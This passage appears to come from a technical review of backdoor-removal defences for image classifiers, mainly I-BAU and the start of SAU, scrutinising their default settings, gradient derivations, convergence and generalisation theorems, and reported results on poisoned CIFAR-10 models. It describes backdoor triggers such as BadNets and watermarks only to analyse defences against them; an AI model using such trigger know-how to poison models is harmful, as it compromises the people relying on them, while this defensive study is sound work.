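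The settings also vary. Zeng and colleagues' example command for a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor uses a learning rate one hundredth of the paper's, so with Adam the first update moves most weights by about 0.001 instead of 0.1. BackdoorBench, a library for comparing attacks and defences, has its own implementation, and its *defense.i_bau* documentation lists yet another set of defaults.

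| Setting | Paper | Example command | BackdoorBench default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 is usually enough for one target class; 100 in the main GTSRB tests | 3 | 10 |
| Solver steps | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Outer optimiser | SGD or Adam, learning rate 0.1 | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Adam |

K is the number of rounds in the paper but the maximum number of solver steps in both programs. If a comparison reports only "I-BAU with default settings", readers therefore can't tell how long the repair ran or how closely the solver approximated the indirect term. The BackdoorBench documentation describes the hypergradient as a means of training the perturbation, but in the algorithm it updates the model.

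If the user doesn't supply a clean set, the released program takes one from the test set. Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments used a similar split, with a separate 5,000 images for measuring the result. Unless users who rely on the default keep the two groups separate, they will measure accuracy on images the repair has already used.

The number of rounds needed seems to depend even on the graphics card. Zeng and colleagues ran their experiments on Nvidia Titan Xp cards and found that the same experiments needed more rounds on two other card models. They recommend the Titan Xp for reproducing their exact results. They don't explain the difference, but small rounding differences between cards can grow over many update steps. A number of rounds that worked in the paper may therefore not be enough on other hardware.

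## When does the implicit gradient matter, and what does the convergence theorem prove?

I-BAU adds the indirect term to its gradient because Zeng and colleagues don't trust the direct gradient alone. They point out, correctly, that the search for δ rarely reaches the exact maximum. They also claim that Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for the direct gradient, "only holds for convex loss functions", but this is wrong.

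### Danskin's theorem

Let ψ*(θ) be the worst-case loss, the maximum of H(δ, θ) over a set S of perturbations. Danskin's theorem assumes that S is closed and bounded, and that H and its gradient with respect to the weights, ∇₂H, are continuous. If the weights then move in a direction d, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

max_{δ ∈ S*(θ)} dᵀ∇₂H(δ, θ)

where S*(θ) contains every perturbation that reaches the maximum. If only one perturbation δ* reaches it, the rate is dᵀ∇₂H(δ*, θ) in every direction, so the gradient of ψ* is simply the direct gradient at δ*.

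The theorem does not require convexity. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), on adversarial inputs and poisoned models, applies it under the same assumptions, but to a minimum instead of a maximum. For example, the function H = δ sin θ − δ²/2, with |δ| ≤ 2, is not convex in δ or in θ. Its maximum over δ is at δ* = sin θ, where H = (sin²θ)/2. The derivative of this maximum is sin θ cos θ, which equals the direct gradient, δ* cos θ. Zeng and colleagues may have been thinking of an additional result that textbooks often include with the theorem, which is that ψ* is convex if H is convex in θ.

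The theorem assumes that the search set is closed and bounded and that the loss is continuously differentiable. I-BAU's norm ball meets the first condition. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) can't apply the theorem directly because it searches over probability distributions instead of single perturbations, and its search set need not be closed and bounded. The second condition is more of a problem. Cevher (2024) points out in *Mathematics of Data* that the loss is not continuously differentiable in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, or max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several values. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the theorem's conclusions should still hold for such networks, and their experiments supported this.

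A different difficulty arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Madry and colleagues deduced that a step against the gradient at any exact maximum lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The problem also appears in a simple case with two weights and two tied perturbations. Suppose the gradients are (2, 1) for the first perturbation and (−2, 1) for the second. A step of 0.1 against the first gradient moves the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). This lowers the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second by 0.3, so the worst-case loss also rises by 0.3. Moving the weights by (0, −0.1) would have lowered both losses by 0.1.

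To fix this, Latorre and colleagues compute gradients at several adversarial examples and combine them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as a search for the best weighted average of these gradients. In the example above, equal weights give (0, 1), which lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training and that training was more stable. Ordinary adversarial training still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a result they say current theory can't explain.

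*Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) notes that Danskin's theorem in general gives only directional derivatives, and proves that the gradient computed at an exact maximum equals the gradient of ψ* if both gradients exist. Exact ties for the highest loss are rare at any given weights, but min-max training tends to produce near-ties because it keeps lowering whichever loss is highest. A model with several triggers may therefore pass through weights at which repairing it against one trigger strengthens another. The indirect term doesn't help, because I-BAU computes it around a single δ.

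The remaining reason is the first one Zeng and colleagues give, that the search is inexact. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise warns that a substantially suboptimal perturbation can make the weight update misleading. However, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) observes that ordinary adversarial training works well in practice even though its search is inexact and Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply. An inexact search is therefore a reason to consider a correction, but it does not show that one is necessary.

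### When the indirect term is zero

At an exact maximum inside the norm ball, the indirect term (∇δ)ᵀ∇₁H is zero because ∇₁H is zero.

At a maximum on the edge of the ball, ∇₁H is usually not zero, because a larger perturbation would do more harm. The true indirect term still vanishes. In the L2 norm, the gradient at such a maximum must point straight outwards, since otherwise δ could slide along the edge to a higher loss. So ∇₁H = λδ for some λ ≥ 0. As long as the maximum stays on the edge when the weights change, ‖δ(θ)‖² = C², and differentiating this gives (∇δ)ᵀδ = 0. Therefore

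(∇δ)ᵀ∇₁H = λ(∇δ)ᵀδ = 0

The best perturbation can move only along the edge, at right angles to the gradient, so its movement doesn't change the loss to first order.

I-BAU's formula has no term for the bound on δ. When δ is on the edge of the allowed region, the formula adds −λ(∇²₁₂H)ᵀ(∇₁²H)⁻¹δ to the direct gradient, and this correction is generally not zero. If the search ends exactly at a maximum on the edge, the direct gradient is already right, so the correction introduces an error, as in the worked example with a bound of 0.5.

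The correction is most useful when the search approaches a maximum inside the ball but stops slightly short of it. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) quantifies the benefit for a smooth function with a unique optimum inside the search set. Its results are for a minimum, but they also hold for a maximum after a change of sign. If e is the distance between the returned δ and the exact solution, the error of the direct gradient is at most proportional to e, while the error of the implicit gradient is at most proportional to e².

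Suppose each ascent step reduces the remaining distance to the maximum by a tenth. After ten steps 35% of the initial distance remains, and after twenty steps 12%, which is 0.35². Constants aside, ten steps followed by the correction are about as accurate as twenty steps without it. The correction helps more when the search uses random batches. Ablin and colleagues showed that, with a constant step size ρ, the direct gradient's error settles at a level proportional to √ρ, however long the search runs, while the implicit gradient's error settles at a level proportional to ρ. This is the best theoretical argument for I-BAU's correction, but it assumes that the linear system is solved exactly and that the loss curves downward as a function of the perturbation.

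### A Newton step, or five more ascent steps

To first order, adding the indirect term amounts to taking one Newton step from δ before computing the direct gradient. Whether that step makes δ more harmful depends on the curvature. Write g for ∇₁H and A for the Hessian ∇₁²H. The Newton step is s = −A⁻¹g, and a quadratic approximation predicts that it changes the loss by

gᵀs + ½sᵀAs = −½gᵀA⁻¹g

Along a single direction with slope g and curvature h, this is −g²/(2h). The loss rises if h is negative, meaning H is concave in that direction. If h is positive, the loss falls, so the exact formula moves δ towards a less harmful perturbation.

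This can reverse the direction of the weight update. For example, if H = θδ + δ²/2 with |δ| ≤ 1 and θ = 1, the maximum is at δ = 1, where the loss is 1.5 and the direct gradient is 1, which is correct. At that point g = 2 and both second derivatives are 1, so the indirect term is −2 and the implicit hypergradient is −1. The Newton step moves δ from 1 to −1, the perturbation that does the least harm. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises θ from 1 to 1.1 and the worst-case loss from 1.5 to 1.6.

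I-BAU doesn't usually solve for the exact formula, and this may be what saves it. In this notation, the fixed-point solver repeats v ← (I + αA)v + g. Multiplying by α and writing s = αv gives

s ← s + α(g + As)

This is gradient ascent on the quadratic approximation of H, starting at the current δ. After k solver steps, s is the change in δ that k more of these ascent steps would produce, and the hypergradient is, to first order, the direct gradient at δ + s. Zeng and colleagues don't mention this equivalence, but it follows from their algorithm. With five solver steps, the correction approximates the effect of five more ascent steps with no norm bound.

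In the example, with α = 0.1, five solver steps move δ from 1 to 2.22, and the hypergradient is 2.22 instead of 1. It has the right sign but is too large, because the extra steps move δ outside the permitted range.

The choice of solver therefore matters more than Zeng and colleagues suggest when they offer the fixed-point and conjugate gradient methods as alternatives. Where the loss curves upwards, the conjugate gradient method moves towards the Newton solution from the first step, and so towards a less harmful δ, while the fixed-point method moves towards a more harmful one. In the example above, the conjugate gradient method gives a hypergradient of −1 and the fixed-point method gives 2.22.

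*Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposes taking the Newton step explicitly, updating the inner variable with a Newton step and then the outer variable with the direct gradient. When the inner problem curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, this method converges faster near a solution where the inner problem is concave than methods that use the implicit gradient with ordinary ascent steps. Each step takes a similar amount of computation. Unlike the implicit formula, explicit steps also let a defender check whether the loss increased and shrink δ back to the norm bound.

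### What Theorem 1 states

The convergence theorem of Zeng and colleagues concerns the accuracy of one hypergradient, for one fixed set of weights. It takes its bound from Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation*, and makes these assumptions:

- H is strongly convex in δ, with curvature between μ and L in every direction, where μ > 0.
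- The step size is α = 2/(L + μ), and the ascent map δ + α∇₁H has a unique fixed point δ(θ).
- The first and second derivatives of H change at limited rates as δ changes. The gradient ∇₁H has norm at most G within twice the norm bound, and the mixed matrix ∇²₂₁H has norm at most M.
- The search approaches the fixed point. After t steps, the remaining distance is at most ρ(t)‖δ(θ)‖, where ρ(t) tends to zero.

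The theorem then bounds the difference between the computed hypergradient ∇ψ̃ and the exact gradient ∇ψ at the fixed point:

‖∇ψ̃ − ∇ψ‖ ≤ (c₁ + c₂(1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q)) ρ(t) + c₃qᵗ

Here q = (L − μ)/(L + μ), which lies between 0 and 1. For a step size that doesn't change with the weights, the constants simplify to

c₁ = C(η₂ + η₁M/μ), c₂ = αGC(r₂ + r₁M/μ), c₃ = GM/μ

where η₁ and η₂ limit how fast ∇₁H and ∇₂H change with δ, and r₁ and r₂ do the same for the Hessian and the mixed matrix.

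The c₁ term covers the error from computing the two gradients at the wrong δ. The c₂ term covers the error from computing the second derivatives there, which builds up over the solver steps. Both disappear as the search converges. The last term covers the error from stopping the solver early. All three constants grow as μ shrinks, so the guarantee is weak when the loss is nearly flat in some direction. The first two also grow with the norm bound C, which Zeng and colleagues advise defenders to make large.

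The I-BAU paper's version of the bound uses the same number t for search steps and solver steps. Grazzi and colleagues count the solver steps separately as k, and their last term is c₃qᵏ. I-BAU uses five solver steps, so a longer search doesn't reduce this term. If the sharpest curvature is 100 times the flattest, q is 0.98 and q⁵ is 0.90, so five steps reduce the bound on the solver error by only a tenth. Reducing it to 1% of its initial value would take about 230 steps.

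The theorem also gives no reason to prefer the implicit hypergradient. At the fixed point ∇₁H is zero, so the exact gradient is the direct gradient at δ(θ). Leaving out the indirect term therefore causes an error of at most η₂‖δ − δ(θ)‖ ≤ Cη₂ρ(t). That error is part of c₁ρ(t), and the other terms in the bound are nonnegative, so Theorem 1 never guarantees a smaller error for the implicit hypergradient than this argument does for the direct gradient. This is because Grazzi and colleagues allow the outer loss to differ from the inner one, in which case the indirect term doesn't vanish at the solution. The squared error of Ablin and colleagues depends on the two losses being the same, an assumption Theorem 1 doesn't use.

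### Convex or concave?

The first assumption has the wrong sign for a search that maximises H. The ascent map is Φ = δ + α∇₁H, and its derivative is I + αA. If H is strongly convex, every curvature h lies between μ and L, so the map multiplies a small displacement from the fixed point in the corresponding direction by 1 + αh > 1. Repeating the map therefore moves δ away from the fixed point. The fixed point is also the minimum of H, so it is the least harmful perturbation.

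Zeng and colleagues obtain a contraction, a map that always brings two points closer together, because their proof gives the derivative as I − αA. That is the derivative of a descent step, but their inner loop takes ascent steps. Grazzi and colleagues avoid this problem because their inner loop minimises a loss. Assuming concavity instead of convexity fixes the algebra. Every h then lies between −L and −μ, the factors 1 + αh lie between −q and q, and the ascent map contracts towards a maximum.

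The corrected assumption is still hard to meet. A network built from ReLU units and linear layers is linear within any region of inputs where each unit stays on the same side of zero. There, the class scores are z = Wx + b for some matrix W, and the cross-entropy loss is

log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y

where y is the true class. The first part is convex in z and the second is linear, so the loss is convex in the input. In symbols, the Hessian for one image is Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p holds the predicted probabilities. For any direction u, uᵀ times this matrix times u is the variance of the entries of Wu under those probabilities, and a variance is never negative. Averaging over images doesn't change this.

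So inside such a region, H never has the downward curvature that the corrected theorem needs. ResNet-18, which Zeng and colleagues also tested, is a network of this kind when batch normalisation runs in evaluation mode. Smooth activation functions, or batch normalisation in training mode, can add curvature of either sign. A ReLU network's loss can bend downwards only at the kinks between regions, and automatic differentiation does not capture that curvature.

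The Hessian may not have an inverse. With ten classes, diag(p) − ppᵀ has rank at most 9, so each image adds a matrix of rank at most 9 to the Hessian of a ReLU network. The smallest clean set in Zeng and colleagues' tests has 100 images, which limits the Hessian's rank to 900. Because δ has 3,072 values, the Hessian would need rank 3,072 to have an inverse, so the exact implicit hypergradient doesn't exist in this case. A five-step solver still returns an answer because it never inverts the matrix.

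A norm penalty would fix much of this. Suppose the search maximises H − γ‖δ‖², and the curvature of H lies between 0 and L. The penalty subtracts 2γ from every curvature, so the penalised loss is strongly concave if γ > L/2. With γ = L, the curvatures lie between −2L and −L. The best step size then gives q = 1/3, so five solver steps leave about 0.4% of the initial solver error. Citing Sinha and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which a large enough penalty on the distance between the adversarial and original inputs makes the inner Hessian negative definite.

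However, a penalty strong enough to satisfy the theorem may keep the search from reaching a large trigger. At the penalised maximum, 2γδ = ∇₁H, so doubling γ halves δ unless the gradient grows. If only the inner loss contains the penalty, leaving out the indirect term gives the wrong gradient even after a perfect search. Ablin and colleagues show that the implicit gradient's error is then proportional to e instead of e². A penalty also does not smooth out the upward kinks of a ReLU network, where the slope jumps.

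The norm bound can make the search converge without a penalty. Near a maximum on the edge of the L2 ball, an ascent step multiplies a small sideways displacement by 1 + αh. Shrinking δ back to the bound then divides that displacement by 1 + αλ, where λ = ‖∇₁H‖/C. With a small enough step size, the two operations together contract whenever h is less than λ, even if h is positive. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case because its map leaves out the shrinking step. Grazzi and colleagues also say their theory doesn't yet cover inner problems that contract only locally.

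### From an accurate gradient to a repaired model

Even with the signs corrected, the theorem proves only that each hypergradient approaches the right value as the number of inner steps grows. It doesn't cover how the weights change from one round to the next, although Zeng and colleagues conclude that their analysis "verified the convergence" of I-BAU.

A standard argument goes one step further under an extra assumption. Suppose the gradient of ψ* changes at a rate of at most L_ψ as the weights change, the step size β is at most 1/L_ψ, and every hypergradient has an error of at most ε. Over K rounds, the average squared size of the true gradient is then at most

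2(ψ*(θ₁) − min ψ*)/(βK) + ε²

For large K and small ε, the gradient must be small in at least some rounds. This guarantee isn't useful for a single round, which was usually enough in Zeng and colleagues' tests. A small gradient also doesn't imply a small loss, since the weights may have reached a poor local minimum or a flat region. Grazzi and colleagues warn that gradient descent with a more precise hypergradient may get trapped more easily in a bad local minimum. The extra assumption can also fail for a worst-case loss, whose gradient may jump when a different perturbation becomes the most harmful.

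Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that adversarial training may not converge even for a linear classifier if the attacker and the classifier take turns choosing their best response, although a robust equilibrium exists in their game. Their proof doesn't apply directly to I-BAU, which changes the weights by one gradient step per round instead of training to a full best response, but it does show that an exact inner search is not enough to guarantee convergence.

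### Experiments on the indirect term

No experiment in Zeng and colleagues' main evaluation isolates the indirect term. Their stability comparison changes the search method as well as adding the term, and their other comparisons are with quite different defences. The rapid fall in ASR is therefore evidence for I-BAU as a whole but only weak evidence for the indirect term, especially when the repair is a single Adam update, which depends mainly on the gradient's signs.

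Grazzi and colleagues tested what happens when the contraction assumption fails, but on a different problem. They trained networks whose output is the fixed point of a repeated map, using 5,000 handwritten digits and 20 steps each for the inner problem and the solver. When they forced the map to contract, training was stable with every method of computing the hypergradient. Without that constraint, the implicit methods were unstable at all but a few learning rates, while differentiating through the inner steps was less affected. I-BAU uses an implicit method and doesn't enforce contraction, although its five solver steps limit how far the correction can grow.

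Later work also uses implicit gradients for other kinds of unlearning. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* uses them to make a model forget particular training data while an auditor tries to detect traces of those data. Success in that task would not show whether I-BAU needs its implicit-gradient correction, because detecting those traces is a different problem from finding one universal perturbation.

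A direct test would take little compute. It would compare three versions of the repair, all using the same poisoned models, gradient-ascent search, clean images and optimiser. The first would use the direct gradient, the second would add the indirect term, and the third would use the direct gradient after five more ascent steps. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of the indirect term. The third would show whether extra ascent steps, which need no second derivatives and can respect the norm bound, have the same effect.

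## Does resistance learned from a few clean images carry over to new ones?

I-BAU trains a model to resist perturbations of a few thousand clean images, but the attacker will put the trigger on other images. Resistance doesn't always carry over. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a CIFAR-10 network that, after ordinary adversarial training, correctly classified about 96% of perturbed training images but only 47% of perturbed test images. Zeng and colleagues study the question with two theorems, one for linear models and one for neural networks, and with experiments.

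### What a generalisation bound is

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error rate on all the inputs it might receive and its error rate on its training images. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on this gap. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) defines a learning method as generalising if the bound approaches zero as the training set grows.

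The bounds of Zeng and colleagues have a standard form:

true error ≤ training error + 2 × Rademacher complexity + an allowance for an unlucky sample

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit noise. Each training image gets a random sign, +1 or −1. A model's score is the average, over the images, of its output times the image's sign. The complexity is the best score in the class, averaged over all random choices of signs. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the class can match any signs, the complexity is 1. The bound is then useless, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

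### Theorem 2: linear models

A linear model computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of the pixel values. For such models, Theorem 2 gives

Pr[error on x + δ] ≤ R̂ + 2B(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

B bounds the norm of the weights, χ the L2 norm of an image, and C the norm of δ. The inequality fails with probability ξ. R̂ is the margin error, the share of the n clean images for which, with δ added, the true class's score does not exceed every other class's score by more than a chosen margin γ. The left side counts all misclassified perturbed images, not only those assigned to the attacker's target class, so the theorem concerns recovered accuracy (R-ACC) rather than the attack success rate (ASR).

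The proof multiplies each perturbed image by its random sign ςⱼ and adds the results:

Σ ςⱼ(xⱼ + δ) = Σ ςⱼxⱼ + δ Σ ςⱼ

Because δ is the same for every image, it factors out of the sum. The remaining signs mostly cancel, so they add up to about √n instead of n. With 5,000 images, that is typically about 71, so δ adds little on average. The bound covers every δ in the perturbation set at once, including one the search chose after seeing the clean images. To use it against an unknown trigger, however, the defender needs the largest R̂ over the whole set, which an imperfect search may underestimate.

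The bound is too loose to be informative at realistic sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so its norm is at most √3,072, or 55.4. With C = 10, B = 1 and 5,000 clean images, the complexity term is

2 × (55.4 + 10)/√5,000 = 1.85

A bound of 185% guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The images contribute 1.57 of the 1.85, and the perturbation contributes 0.28. The term falls below 1 at about 17,000 images and reaches 0.1 only at about 1.7 million. With 5,000 images, halving the norm of every image would reduce the term to 1.07, which is still above 1.

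Even these figures are too favourable, because Theorem 2 leaves out two factors. For ordinary linear classification with K classes, the bound from Yin and colleagues has 4K/γ where Theorem 2 has 2. With ten classes and γ = 1, this raises the images' contribution from 1.57 to about 31. The proof in the I-BAU paper treats the model as if it produced a single score and omits the step that converts scores into errors.

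Without the factor 1/γ, the theorem is false. Multiplying all the weights by 0.001 changes no prediction but divides the complexity term by 1,000. The margins shrink too, which would raise R̂ if γ stayed fixed, but without the factor one can choose a smaller γ without increasing the bound. For example, a linear model with 3,072 weights per class can usually fit 2,500 randomly labelled images, yet it will misclassify 90% of new images. With δ = 0, ξ = 5% and small enough weights and γ, Theorem 2 without the factor would limit its error to about 7%. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives a similar warning about neural networks, where a margin bound is valid only if it accounts for the scale of the weights.

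### Where the √d factor comes from

Zeng and colleagues compare Theorem 2 with the bound of Yin and colleagues for attacks that perturb each input separately. That bound has an extra factor of √d in its perturbation term, where d is the number of pixel values (√d is 55.4 for CIFAR-10). Zeng and colleagues conclude that, for large inputs, resistance to backdoors should carry over to new images better than resistance to ordinary adversarial examples.

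But the √d factor comes from the choice of norm. Yin and colleagues limit the perturbation in the L∞ norm and, in the case that gives √d, the weights in the L2 norm. A perturbation that changes each of the d pixel values by ε has an L2 norm of ε√d. Theorem 2 has no explicit √d because C limits the L2 norm and so already includes that factor.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) analyzes linear models for any pair of norms. If separate perturbations have an L2 norm of at most C and the weights have an L2 norm of at most B, the perturbations add at most BC/(2√n) to the Rademacher complexity, whatever the dimension. The corresponding term in Theorem 2's proof is BC/√n, twice as large. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) still lists the 2020 result as the best known for linear models.

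For linear models, then, sharing the perturbation doesn't improve the bound on the gap. It can still help by lowering the training error, because one shared perturbation never increases the error on the clean set more than separate perturbations of the same size do.

### Theorem 3: neural networks

For a network with L layers, Zeng and colleagues adapt a bound that Bartlett and colleagues proved for ordinary training in 2017. Theorem 3 adds to R̂ the same allowance for an unlucky sample, a small term 8/n, and this main term:

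[48 ln n · (‖X‖ + √n) · √ln(2W(W + n)) / (γn)] · ∏ᵢ sᵢϱᵢ · (Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ‖X‖ is the norm of all the clean images taken together, which grows roughly as √n.
- W is the width of the widest layer, counting the input as a layer.
- sᵢ limits how much the weights of layer i can stretch a vector, and ϱᵢ limits how much the activation function can.
- aᵢ limits the total length of the columns of layer i's weight matrix.

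For the first layer, the constant is instead a₁ = a₀(1 + m√n C), where a₀ is an upper bound on the column lengths of the actual weights and m is the number of columns.

This constant comes from treating δ as extra weights. If each row of X is a clean image, each row of Δ is a copy of δ, and A₁ is the first layer's weight matrix, the layer computes

(X + Δ)A₁ = [X I] · [A₁ ; ΔA₁]

where I is the identity matrix and the semicolon means that one matrix sits on top of the other. The right side describes a larger first layer with unperturbed images as input. Bartlett and colleagues' method then applies. It counts how many networks one needs so that every network in the class behaves almost like one of them on the clean images. The larger this number, the larger the Rademacher complexity.

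### More clean images

By the definition above, Theorem 3 doesn't establish generalisation, because its main term grows with the number of clean images, n. The bracketed fraction falls roughly as 1/√n, apart from logarithms, but a₁ grows as √n, so the two cancel and the logarithms make the main term grow. When the first layer dominates the sum, going from 500 to 5,000 clean images raises the main term by about 40%. Zeng and colleagues conclude from the theorem that unlearning generalises better with more clean images, which would be right if a₁ were constant.

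The bound is also far greater than 1, the largest value a probability can take. Suppose m = 32, the number of filters in the first layer of the network used in most of the paper's tests, with n = 5,000, C = 10, and γ, a₀ and all the sᵢ and ϱᵢ set to 1. The main term is then about 550,000, even ignoring ‖X‖ and all the later layers.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, note that many generalization bounds for deep networks are numerically large, and found in experiments that these bounds can increase with the size of the training set. The bound in Theorem 3 also increases with training set size, as its formula shows.

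Writing the first layer differently removes this growth. The extra weights ΔA₁ contain n identical rows, one for each image, so the proof doesn't use the fact that the images share δ. Adding δ to every image adds the same vector, δᵀA₁, to the first layer's output. This needs only one extra row of weights, with an input that is always 1. The constant becomes a₁ = a₀(1 + C), without m or √n, and the main term falls roughly as (ln n)/√n, as it does for ordinary training. More clean images then improve the bound, but it is still about 260 under the same favourable assumptions.

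The bound is loose partly because the proof ignores where the repair starts. The proof covers all networks whose weights are within certain limits, while I-BAU changes a trained network's weights only slightly. The poisoned weights are fixed before the defender draws the clean images, so a proof could measure the later layers' aᵢ from those weights instead of from zero. For a small repair, these constants could be much smaller.

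### Wider networks

Zeng and colleagues also poisoned models of three architectures with the watermark trigger and then repaired them. They measured the error gap with the trigger present and averaged it over five runs. The error gap is the absolute difference between training error and test error.

| Network | Weights | W as listed | Error gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11,689,512 | 512 | 0.35 |
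| GoogLeNet | 6,624,904 | 832 | 0.27 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7,978,856 | 1,024 | 0.24 |

They read this as agreement with Theorem 3, since the gap shrinks as W grows. But W appears in the theorem only inside √ln(2W(W + n)), which increases with W, so a wider network has a slightly worse bound. If the listed widths are used as W, going from 512 to 1,024 with 5,000 images raises the main term by about 2.5%, all else equal. The listed widths also don't fit the theorem's definition of W, which includes the input layer and is therefore at least 3,072 for any network that takes CIFAR-10 images.

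The three networks differ in many ways, including width, depth and how their layers connect. Their gaps differ by at most 0.11 points, or between five and six images out of 5,000.

### Measured gaps and sampling noise

With ResNet-18, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of clean images instead. The average error gap was 1.67 points with 500 images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000. They present this as support for Theorem 3, although the theorem's main term grows as the number of images increases.

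Chance alone would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a repaired model misclassifies 17% of triggered images whether or not it has trained on them, so its true gap is zero. Its measured training and test errors will still differ a little because each comes from a limited number of images. With 5,000 test images, the expected absolute difference is about 1.4 points for 500 clean images, 0.7 for 2,500 and 0.6 for 5,000. The 17% is an assumption, but a moderately different error rate would give differences of similar size.

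The measurements are therefore encouraging for I-BAU but weak evidence for the theorem. They do not show that the repaired models resist this trigger better on the images used for repair than on new ones.

A defender can run a similar check without knowing the trigger. They set aside part of the clean set, search for a harmful δ on the rest, and measure the error that this δ causes on the images they set aside. With 1,000 images set aside, there is a 95% chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by less than 4 percentage points. This bound is far tighter than either theorem's, but it applies only to the δ that the search found.

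### Repair with 100 images

Zeng and colleagues again used the watermark trigger on CIFAR-10 for their most demanding test of a small clean set. Before repair, the model had an ACC of 84.92% and an ASR of 99.96%. They tested the defences already described and DeepInspect, which trains a generator to produce candidate triggers. Each entry below gives ACC, then ASR, in per cent.

| Defence | 2,500 clean images | 500 clean images | 100 clean images |
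|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 78.39 / 6.53 | 78.24 / 25.66 | 84.10 / 99.92 |
| DeepInspect | 80.63 / 10.07 | 80.17 / 1.14 | 69.51 / 1.12 |
| TABOR | 80.23 / 33.40 | 77.03 / 21.92 | 83.50 / 99.69 |
| Fine-pruning | 81.36 / 99.58 | 78.1 / 85.68 | 73.00 / 97.80 |
| Neural attention distillation | 46.8 / 7.12 | 38.5 / 9.08 | 36.14 / 5.76 |
| I-BAU | 82.21 / 6.96 | 80.07 / 5.20 | 76.9 / 4.00 |

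With 100 clean images, about ten per class, I-BAU still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 4.00%. Shrinking the clean set lowered clean accuracy (ACC) from 82.21% to 76.9% but did not weaken resistance to the trigger, since the ASR fell slightly. This is plausible because the model has to learn to ignore only one pattern, but it needs varied examples to stay accurate on ten varied classes.

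DeepInspect and neural attention distillation also kept the ASR below 6% with 100 images, so I-BAU's advantage over them was in clean accuracy. I-BAU lost 8 points, while DeepInspect lost 15 and neural attention distillation lost nearly 49. A model's owner may still find an 8-point loss hard to accept.

The comparison covers only one trigger, probably an easy one. The trigger lies within the norm bound, and in tests with seven triggers, Zeng and colleagues observed that I-BAU seemed to find this watermark and a related square more easily than the others. They attribute this to the attacker's use of optimisation to create these two patterns. The table also omits R-ACC, the subject of Theorems 2 and 3.

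## How does shared adversarial unlearning work?

SAU searches for a separate perturbation for each image, and it updates the weights with an ordinary gradient instead of I-BAU's implicit hypergradient. It also keeps an unchanged copy of the poisoned model throughout the repair. Each perturbation is chosen so that both the copy and the model under repair assign the image to the same wrong class. The weight update then changes the model under repair so that it classifies those images differently from the copy.

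Wei and colleagues derived SAU from an inequality that doesn't assume the same trigger for every image, as I-BAU's single δ does.

### Backdoor risk and adversarial risk

Let h be the model under repair, h_bd the poisoned model and t the attacker's target class. For an image x, let g(x) be the same image with the trigger. The backdoor risk R_bd is the share of clean images that h assigns to t once they carry the trigger, leaving out images that already belong to t. It is the attack success rate (ASR) measured on the clean set. Ideally the defender would minimise

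(error rate on clean images) + λR_bd

where λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a weaker backdoor. But computing R_bd requires the trigger and the target class, and the defender knows neither.

Wei and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound on R_bd that does not depend on the trigger. The simplest is the adversarial risk R_adv, the share of the same images for which at least one perturbation in the set S makes h give a wrong answer. They assume that S contains the change the trigger makes, g(x) − x, for every clean image x. Every image on which the trigger works is then also misclassified under some perturbation in S, so R_bd ≤ R_adv.

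The trigger may differ from image to image, and S doesn't have to be a norm ball. For example, it could contain small warps of the image. In their preprint, Wei and colleagues called the assumption "quite mild" because attackers want triggers that people can't see. They dropped this remark from the published version, and the assumption often fails in their own tests. For instance, the white BadNets square changes some pixel values by much more than the 0.2 that SAU's search allows.

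R_adv is also a poor measure of the backdoor because it can be far larger than R_bd, as it was when ordinary adversarial training was used to repair the Tiny ImageNet model.

### Shared adversarial examples

The poisoned model helps to tell which adversarial examples matter. Suppose that the image shows a cat, the target class is "plane", and a perturbation makes the model under repair give a wrong answer. There are three possibilities:

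| Poisoned model's answer | Answer of the model under repair | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | Plane | Shared: both models give the same wrong answer |
| Cat | Dog | Only the model under repair is wrong |
| Plane | Dog | Both are wrong, but in different ways |

When the trigger works against the poisoned model on an image x, h_bd(g(x)) = t. If it also works against the model under repair, then h(g(x)) = t, and the triggered image is a shared adversarial example. If the two models disagree about the triggered image, the attack on the model under repair has failed. So for these images, a defender who only wants to lower the ASR can ignore every perturbation on which the models disagree.

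Wei and colleagues use this to define a smaller quantity, the sub-adversarial risk R_sub. It is again a share of the clean images outside class t, with different rules for different images:

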